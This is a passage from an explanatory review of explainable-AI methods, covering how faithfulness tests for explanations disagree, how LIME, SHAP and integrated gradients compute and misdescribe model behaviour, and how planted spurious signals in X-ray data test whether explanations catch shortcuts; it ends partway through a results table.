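Demographic parity and equal opportunity test fairness more directly than a local explanation does, because they compare approval or error rates between groups over many decisions, while a local explanation describes only one. But equal rates do not rule out unequal treatment either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. If both took on more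 debt, it might refuse only the first.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc explanations can never prove that a model's reasoning is free of such bias. That would require knowing how a person's other features would have differed if they had belonged to another group, which one cannot learn from data on inputs and outputs without assumptions about what causes what. Explanations can still reveal some unfairness, as the charts with a bar for gender did.

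Organisations may also lack the data to compare groups. US lenders are not allowed to consider gender when deciding on loans, and the loan records that Goyal and colleagues used did not include it, so they had to invent it. An applicant who receives only the reasons for their own refusal cannot compare groups either.

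## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers test an explanation by changing the model's input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. They rely on such tests because nobody has a list of a large model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. The tests can show that a claim about a model is false, but different tests often rank the faithfulness of the same two explanations differently. A faithfulness score therefore means little to anyone who does not know how the test works.

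### Three standard measures

Goyal and colleagues could take their charts straight from their credit models' weights, but a neural network offers no such shortcut. When an explanation gives every feature a score, however, the scores imply predictions that researchers can test. If a word has a score of 0.6, deleting it should lower the output by 0.6. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far such predictions miss:

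infidelity = average of [(φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's output. I lists how much the test lowers each feature, and φ lists the explanation's scores. The first part of the formula is the change in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual change. The test averages the squared errors over many changes to the input, so zero is a perfect result.

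Many explanations only name the important parts of an input without scoring them. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, propose two measures based on the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

- Sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the named parts
- Comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability with the named parts deleted

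Sufficiency tests whether the named parts are enough to produce the answer. Despite the name, a low score is better, because it means the model loses little when given only those parts. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needs the named parts, so a high score is better.

An explanation that included the entire text would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero but give the reader no information. Adding irrelevant words to an explanation also does not lower its comprehensiveness score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods when each selects the same share of the text.

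In one of their tests, on film reviews, they ranked the words by attention weights and by LIME scores. The attention ranking agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability more, by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random words. By these measures, the attention ranking was more plausible and LIME's was more faithful. LIME may have had an advantage because it computes its scores in a way similar to the test.

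Yeh and colleagues show that this kind of advantage is common. For each way of changing the input, they work out which explanation has the lowest infidelity, and they find that the choice of changes largely determines which explanation scores best. If the test makes a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation is a record of how the output changes each time. If it sets groups of features to zero and weights the groups in a particular way, the best explanation is the set of Shapley values, the game-theory quantities on which SHAP is based.

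### How the measures disagree

The measures can give conflicting results even for a very short text. Suppose a model estimates the probability that the film review "Never dull, brilliant" is positive. The table gives hypothetical outputs for the whole review and for parts of it.

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Never dull, brilliant | 1.0 |
| Brilliant | 0.9 |
| Dull | 0.3 |
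| Never dull | 0.9 |
| Never brilliant | 0.4 |

One explanation names "brilliant" as the reason for the positive verdict, and another names "dull". "Brilliant" scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.1 (1.0 − 0.9) against 0.7 (1.0 − 0.3). "Dull" scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, with 0.6 (1.0 − 0.4) against 0.1 (1.0 − 0.9), because deleting "dull" leaves "Never brilliant".

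Both results are correct. "Brilliant" is enough for a positive verdict but not necessary, since "never dull" is also enough. "Dull" is not enough by itself, but removing it makes "never" apply to the wrong word.

Either explanation could have the lower infidelity, depending on which words the test deletes. Suppose the first scores "brilliant" 0.7 and "dull" 0.1, the second scores them 0.1 and 0.6, and both score "never" zero. If the test deletes only "brilliant" or only "dull", the second explanation predicts both changes in the model's output exactly, while the first has an infidelity of 0.305. If the test instead deletes every word except one of these two, the first explanation predicts both changes exactly, and the second has an infidelity of 0.305.

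Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the measures can conflict even when adding a feature cannot lower the output. The conflict therefore doesn't require a word like "never", which raises the probability in one context and lowers it in another. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. They compare three explanations of that output, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

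| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature but scores worst on the other two measures.

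### Deleted features and unfamiliar inputs

Deleting part of an input can also change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A model trained on complete photographs may behave erratically when most of the pixels are grey. If its output changes, the deleted pixels may have mattered, or the image may have been too unlike the training photographs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the original fall happened because the altered images were unlike those the classifier was trained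 on.

One test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every photograph by importance, replace the highest-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and train a new model from scratch. If the ranking is good, this removes the most informative pixels first, so the new model's accuracy should drop faster than it would with a random ranking.

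Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using a small artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried any information. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they removed the first informative feature.

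On real photographs, three widely used methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine scores from many slightly altered copies of each image, did much better.

Retraining solves one problem but produces a new model, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions about that model may not hold for the original. For example, the original might rely entirely on the word "brilliant". If researchers delete that word from every review and retrain, the new model can learn to use "superb" instead. Its accuracy will hardly change, so an explanation that correctly identified "brilliant" as important will look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend deleting features in stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last substitute is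 gone.

Another limitation of ROAR, noted in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), is that it tests which features matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a single prediction, which is what a refused loan applicant would ask about.

The uniform colour is also a problem, because if the deleted pixels form the outline of a bird, the new model may recognise the bird from the gap. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several attempts to fix problems with the replacement value. One of them, Eval-X, trains a single extra model on images with random pixels missing, so that images with gaps resemble its training data. This avoids training a new model for every explanation method, but it still tests a substitute for the original model.

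Removing a feature from a loan application can mean different things. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to remove a person's income. A researcher could set it to a fixed value, replace it with the incomes of randomly chosen applicants, or replace it with the incomes of applicants who are similar in other respects. Random incomes can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a very low salary and a very large mortgage. Incomes from similar applicants avoid this, but they are harder to estimate and can carry over the influence of the remaining features. The last two methods give the same results only if income is unrelated to the other features.

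### Explanations that pass for the wrong reason

Even if a model's output responds as an explanation implies, the model may be computing it in a different way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with the insertion test, a graded version of sufficiency. The test starts from a blank image, restores the pixels in the order of importance given by the explanation, and averages the model's probability for its original answer across the steps.

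Zhang and McMillan wrote a program that searches directly for the ranking with the highest insertion score. With one standard network and 3,000 photographs, its rankings averaged 0.849, while the best of 11 existing methods scored 0.566.

For each intact photograph, they then switched off the internal feature detectors that most supported the model's answer, until that answer's probability had fallen by at least half. With those detectors still off, they repeated the insertion test. Eight existing methods kept between 38% and 46% of their scores, but the optimised rankings kept 82%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen detectors made almost no difference to any method. The pixels favoured by the optimised rankings could therefore produce the original answer largely without the computation that had first produced it. The same search could also make a network give a requested answer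 to an all-black image, and it succeeded for more than 90% of the answers tried in each of six networks.

These rankings also did worse than all 11 existing methods on the opposite test, which deletes the most important pixels first, so running both tests would have given some warning.

Zhang and McMillan built their rankings to exploit the test, so the experiment does not show that ordinary explanations mislead in this way. Their internal check also has weaknesses, because switching off detectors can put a network into an unnatural state and there is no agreed score above which an explanation counts as unfaithful. A similar check on a vision transformer, another type of network, did not separate the optimised rankings from those of two existing methods.

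A more direct way to evaluate a test is to give it explanations known to be false. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues did this in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), using graph neural networks, which classify sets of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. In the networks they studied, one part selects some points as the explanation and a second part has to produce the answer from that selection, which seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

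In one task, the right answer depended on whether a graph had more blue points than red ones. Every graph also had one green point and one violet point, which had no bearing on the answer. The researchers trained the first part of the model to select the violet point when there were more blue points and the green point otherwise, so the second part could get the answer from the selected point's colour. The model was almost always right, but its explanations showed only the green or violet point. A lender could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on race.

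Many existing faithfulness measures failed to reject such explanations. Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter version of sufficiency that covers more kinds of change to the unselected points, and they found it more reliable. Other researchers plant a signal in the training data so that they know the right answer, then check whether explanations identify it.

### Matching the test to the use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect faithfulness tests to disagree. Anyone designing a test that changes a model's input must choose which comparisons to make, what kind of response counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures in terms of these choices, which makes it easy to see where the measures differ.

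The sufficiency test, for example, deletes everything except the features an explanation names, while the comprehensiveness test deletes only those features. Comprehensiveness scores rise when the model's probability falls, but a measure called PGI counts a change in either direction. Infidelity averages the squared differences between predicted and actual changes, and another measure calculates the correlation between them. Doubling every score in a correct explanation would leave the correlation perfect but increase the infidelity.

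Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement arises because people rarely specify what an explanation means. An explanation that names "brilliant" could mean that the word is enough for a positive verdict or that the model would have reached a different verdict without it. People can judge whether an explanation is accurate only after settling what it means, which depends on its use. An auditor who suspects that a postcode alone can trigger a refusal needs a test of whether one feature is enough, while an applicant who wants to know which change would help needs a test of how changing a feature affects the decision.

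The choice of test therefore needs a justification, which can come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it or its purpose. These grounds do not always determine which test to use. Shanklin and colleagues applied them to the letters that US lenders send to refused applicants, and could justify one choice but found competing considerations on another.

Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. It excludes ROAR, which involves training new models, and Zhang and McMillan's check on what happens inside a network. It therefore cannot settle whether an explanation should match the model's computation as well as its behaviour. An explanation that matches the behaviour may be enough for a refused applicant. A developer who wants to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar cases has more reason to care about the computation, because two computations that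 give the same answers on existing data may give different answers on new data.

### Is faithfulness still a sensible goal?

Some researchers take a more pessimistic view of the conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues quote one study's conclusion that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Improving an explanation by one measure may also make it worse by another, as happened when Zhang and McMillan optimised for insertion.

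Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that changing which alterations a test allows can move an explanation's faithfulness score across the measure's whole range. In an experiment with three graph networks, changing the alterations also changed which network's explanations scored as most faithful, although the gaps between networks were small compared with the variation between training runs. They also question whether developers should always aim for faithfulness.

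But their doubt about the goal comes from a separate argument. In some graph networks, every point within a certain distance can affect the answer. A perfectly faithful explanation has to include all of them, so it does not show which ones mattered most. This is an argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, and it does not apply to networks that first select part of the graph. It is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

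The conflict between measures is a weaker reason to abandon faithfulness. In the film review, the word "brilliant" is enough for the model to reach a positive verdict, but the model would reach the same verdict without it. Sufficiency correctly measures the first fact and comprehensiveness the second, so they conflict only if someone treats both as measures of a single quality.

However, the conflict is a good reason to distrust a faithfulness score reported without details of the test. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could choose settings that make its explanations look faithful and not disclose them. Anyone relying on such a score needs to know which changes the bank tested and why those changes suit the decision.

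## When do feature attributions misdescribe a model?

Feature attributions usually mislead because people think the scores measure something that the method does not calculate. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients each calculate a well-defined quantity, but a high score does not always mean that the model uses the feature, and a positive score does not always mean that raising the feature would raise the output. The scores can also depend heavily on choices that the reader never sees.

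### How the three methods compute scores

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from the size of the loan and whether the applicant rents. The table gives its estimates in percent.

| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 10 | 20 |
| Large loan | 30 | 60 |

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. The fitted weights are the scores, and a penalty usually keeps them small. For a renter who wants a large loan, the copies that count most differ from the original in only one feature. Changing the loan alone lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, and changing the housing alone lowers it to 30%, so LIME's scores would be close to 40 for the loan and 30 for the housing.

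SHAP estimates Shapley values, which compare the applicant with a reference, here a homeowner who wants a small loan. The method switches the reference's facts to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fact adds:

score of a feature = average over all orders of (output with the feature added − output just before)

If the loan comes first, it adds 20 points and renting then adds 30. If renting comes first, it adds 10 and the loan adds 40. The averages are 30 for the loan and 20 for renting. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference people, and it samples the orders because there are too many to try.

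Integrated gradients works on models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input, and tracks the slope of the output for each feature:

score of a feature = (actual value − baseline value) × average slope along the line

If a smooth formula fills in the values between the four cells of the table, the slope for the loan rises from 20 to 40 along the line, and the slope for renting rises from 10 to 30. The scores are again 30 and 20, but the two methods often differ on more complicated models.

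The SHAP and integrated-gradients scores add up to 50, the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference's, a property called completeness. LIME's scores add up to 70 because both include the extra 20 points of risk that arise only when someone rents and wants a large loan. Neither set of scores is wrong, but they suit different questions. An applicant who wants to know what a smaller loan would do needs LIME's 40, while someone who wants to divide the whole difference between the two facts needs the 30 from SHAP and integrated gradients.

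### Features that move together

Real features are often correlated, and the scores then depend on how a method handles a feature whose value it treats as unknown. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and never uses x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both are either +1 or −1, with an average of 0. What are the Shapley values when both features are 1?

The calculation uses the model's average output when only some features are known. The conditional version takes the missing values from people who share the known values, while the marginal version takes them from random people, which breaks the correlation between known and missing features.

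| Known features | Average output, conditional | Average output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both score 0.5. In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 either way and x₂ never adds anything, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The marginal scores describe the model's formula, while the conditional scores describe how much each feature reveals about the output. Someone who knew only x₂ could predict the output perfectly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. In Goyal's credit model, which penalised women's colleges but never received gender, gender would have a marginal score of zero but a non-zero conditional score,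 because it carries information about the college. The conditional score would expose the proxy, but it could also lead a careless reader to think the model used gender directly.

The drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1. Suppose the formula were 11x₁ − 10x₂ instead. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case, this gives the same output as x₁ alone, yet the marginal scores at (1, 1) are 11 and −10. These scores describe the formula correctly, and a developer who expects the correlation to break in future data should want to know them, but they would bewilder an applicant whose output is 1.

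The conditional version gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both formulas, so it cannot distinguish them. Its averages are also harder to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current software packages for this approach do not give confidence intervals with established guarantees.

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal averages were the better choice, because dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, default to marginal values. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative that separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features,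 but users must supply knowledge of what causes what.

The version of Shapley values that people find clearest may not be the one that describes the model most accurately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one version the clearest, but that version fills in every unknown feature independently of all the others, so it creates even more impossible combinations of feature values than the marginal version does.

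### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlation also allows equally accurate models to rely on different features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that receives both income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrains the model with a different random seed, SHAP's top-ranked feature may change from income to the debt ratio. The researchers found such unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

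They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking method can avoid the problem. If one retrained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them, and one that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. They propose averaging the scores from about 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the features cannot be separated.

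Such an average is useful for learning about the data and the training procedure, but it is less suitable for explaining a particular refusal, because the lender used one model, and that model may well have relied on income. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly, so the mistake lies in treating one model's ranking as a fact about borrowers.

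Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the explanations of pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three highest-scoring features differed, and in 8.0% all three did. In census data, sex sometimes appeared among the top three for a linear model but not for a model made of decision trees. An auditor who saw only the tree model's explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the linear model relied on sex.

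### Would more income help?

People often take a positive attribution for income to mean that earning more would help. The two models in the table use only income to give an approval score out of 100, and their outputs follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| £30,000 | 50 | 70 |
| £40,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
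| £45,000 | 65 | 55 |

Income is the only feature, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. SHAP and integrated gradients each give it +20 in both models. But another £5,000 of income would raise the applicant's score by five points in model A and lower it by five in model B.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model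 could be any of a rich class, such as neural networks that can represent functions made of straight segments.

Under these assumptions, someone who tries to tell from the score alone whether the output rises or falls near the input faces a strict limit:

guaranteed accuracy on rising models + guaranteed accuracy on falling models ≤ 100%

"Guaranteed" refers to the model on which the person's rule does worst. Tossing a coin achieves 50% + 50%, so no way of reading the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as the output changing or staying the same.

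The proof generalises the income example. It starts with a model that behaves in any chosen way near the input, then changes the model's output elsewhere. This changes the average output over the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the score. The score can thus take any value while the behaviour near the input stays the same. Linearity extends the argument to one feature among many. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls, and a rule that uses only the score must treat them alike.

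A theorem about the worst case might matter little if such models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curves with randomly drawn coefficients. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope at the input had opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary records (including credit approvals) and three of images, and examined 20 inputs. They asked whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the records, but no method did well on the images.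 The image result is less damaging to the methods than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually use a heatmap to find a region.

The remedy is to state the question precisely and then query the model. To learn whether an extra £5,000 of income would help an applicant, a lender can add it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are needed for harder questions. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, five queries are enough. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so direct queries work best for narrow questions.

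The theorem rules out relying on such scores alone to predict how a complex model will respond to a change. All the usual methods still describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Someone who knows more about the model than its scores may also do better than guessing. The theorem does not show that the scores are false, since +20 is exactly how much the applicant's income adds compared with the baseline in both models. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, although Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the two cannot coexist.

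### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse a score's sign without any change to the model. In model A, the applicant's income scores +20 against a baseline of £20,000 and, if the line continues upwards, −20 against a baseline of £60,000. Both scores are correct, but only the negative one would support a refusal letter that listed income as a reason.

Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including zero for every feature, the average of the data, a random sample of real cases and, for images, a blurred copy. Each has side effects. For example, if the baseline for integrated gradients is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of zero because it matches the baseline. A model that recognised an animal by its black stripes would appear not to use them.

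In Bilodeau's experiments, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum, and no one could have known this in advance. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, also describes how strongly the choice of baseline can affect an explanation. It cites advice to choose a baseline that suits the explanation's purpose. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn more from being compared with people the lender narrowly accepted than with an average borrower.

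With text, the baseline is often a blank or masked word, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) address this by training a language model to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a familiar input that means "no information here". This makes the effect of removing a word easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide whether removal is the right comparison.

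### Nearly identical people, different explanations

Small changes to an input can also change its attribution scores a great deal. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) cite examples for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They also prove that giving people useful advice can conflict with the seemingly reasonable requirement that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations.

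"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" treats attribution scores as directions in which to change each feature. An explanation is useful in this sense if it points towards a change that the person can make and that improves the output enough. It is robust if it never jumps suddenly as the input changes. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that for any way of measuring improvement there is a model for which no attribution method can be both robust and useful to everyone who has such a change available.

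They illustrate the proof with a model whose output is x². Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. When x is above 0.75, only increasing it achieves this, so the score must be positive. When x is below −0.75, only decreasing it does, so the score must be negative. Between those values, either direction works. If the score changes from negative to positive without a jump, it must be zero somewhere in that range, and a person at that point gets no advice even though both directions would work.

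Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card inspired a more familiar example. A program accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, the applicant could fix the photograph by making the background either darker or lighter. For such a photograph, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all produced flat maps that showed neither solution.

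This conflict arises whenever some people need to move in the opposite direction from others, which is possible in most models more complex than a weighted sum. Fokkema and colleagues think that useful advice should take priority over robustness. A counterfactual explanation that gives the nearest sufficient change always identifies a workable option if one exists, but it may recommend different changes to two almost identical people. The researchers suggest listing several options instead of one. The lists for two similar people could then be similar, even if the best option on each was different.

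### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

A saliency map can look convincing even when it hardly depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both tests.

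When researchers scrambled parts of the network, maps based on plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a method based on one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced nearly the same map however much of the network they scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

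With integrated gradients, the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. The outline remained because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries parts of the input image into the map. Someone who judged the map by eye could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working model.

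Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may do so too. They designed tasks in which a correct map would look different from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both for an untrained one.

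Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. However, its maps of ordinary photographs are still uninformative about the network, since they stayed the same when the network's weights were randomised. In Hooker's retraining test, guided backpropagation also did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, because a method can pass it and still be inaccurate.

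### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared how six attribution methods explained the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and how they count effects that depend on several features at once. It then searches for groups of inputs on which the methods agree.

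Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as when LIME gives the large loan 40 and SHAP gives it 30. But when they disagree, an organisation can choose the explanation that suits it best. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations misleading.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are accurate either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that meet the standard mathematical requirements tend to produce similar scores, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. SHAP and integrated gradients both give income a score of +20, but under model B that score would mislead an applicant who took it as advice to earn more.

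### Features inside language models

Researchers now apply attribution methods to the internal workings of language models as well as to their inputs. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo's idea to these features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They extracted features from trained language models and from versions with random weights, then used standard automatic procedures to describe and rate the features. In many settings, features from the two kinds of model received similar ratings, so a high rating does not establish that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

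A more direct test is to change a feature and see how the model's output changes. But features can interact, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete account would require a separate run for every combination, which is about a million runs for twenty components. Researchers therefore often rely on gradients, which are much faster to compute but can approximate the real effects poorly.

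*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) compared attribution scores with the measured effects of boosting features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge from the model's internal features whether a film-review sentence was positive. They scored each feature's contribution to each probe's judgments with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they boosted 116 features one at a time and measured how far this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

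For the probe that was a small neural network, the three methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably predict whether boosting a feature would make GPT-2 favour the positive or the negative word.

The researchers also edited sentences to change the sentiment in known places. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP did so 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, leaving no single change large enough to detect.

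These results may understate SHAP's accuracy. The scores explained the probe, but the experiment measured effects on GPT-2's output, so SHAP could have described the probe correctly even if the probe relied on features that mattered little to GPT-2. The experiment also covered only one layer of one small model on one task. But researchers usually use a probe to learn about the language model, and the close agreement between the three methods would have given them false confidence about that model.

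## How are explanations checked against the training data?

Explanations can often confirm that a model relies on a spurious signal someone already suspects, but they are poor at alerting people to one nobody suspects. Researchers found this by planting spurious signals in training data, so they knew what the model was relying on. Another kind of explanation lists the training examples that led to an output, and researchers check it by retraining the model on altered data. These explanations can be accurate for small, simple models, but the usual methods are much less reliable for language models.

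### A hospital tag on an X-ray

A model built to detect arthritis in X-rays may instead respond to a hospital's tag on the image. Ribeiro's experiment with wolves and huskies suggests that explanations could reveal this to an engineer who has to approve the model and has never thought about tags, but the snow in those photographs was easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

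The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a slight blur in the background. They added the signal only to images from one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, so a model could use it as a shortcut to identify that class.

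A model may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers checked that it had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often its answer changed:

spurious score = share of these images that the model moves to the signal's class once the signal is added

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Anyone who suspects a particular signal can run this check without using an explanation of the model.

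The researchers then tested three types of explanation. The first was feature attribution, for which they used saliency maps from four methods. The second was concept activation, in which a person supplies images that share a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and a method called TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a class depends on that concept. The third ranks the training images by their influence on an output.

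They compared saliency maps with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- Known signal: the faulty model's map of a tagged image against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern: the faulty model's map of an untagged image against the clean model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
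- False alarm: the clean model's map of a tagged image against the ideal map for a faulty model. A high score is bad, because the map blames a tag that the model ignores.

The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
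| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

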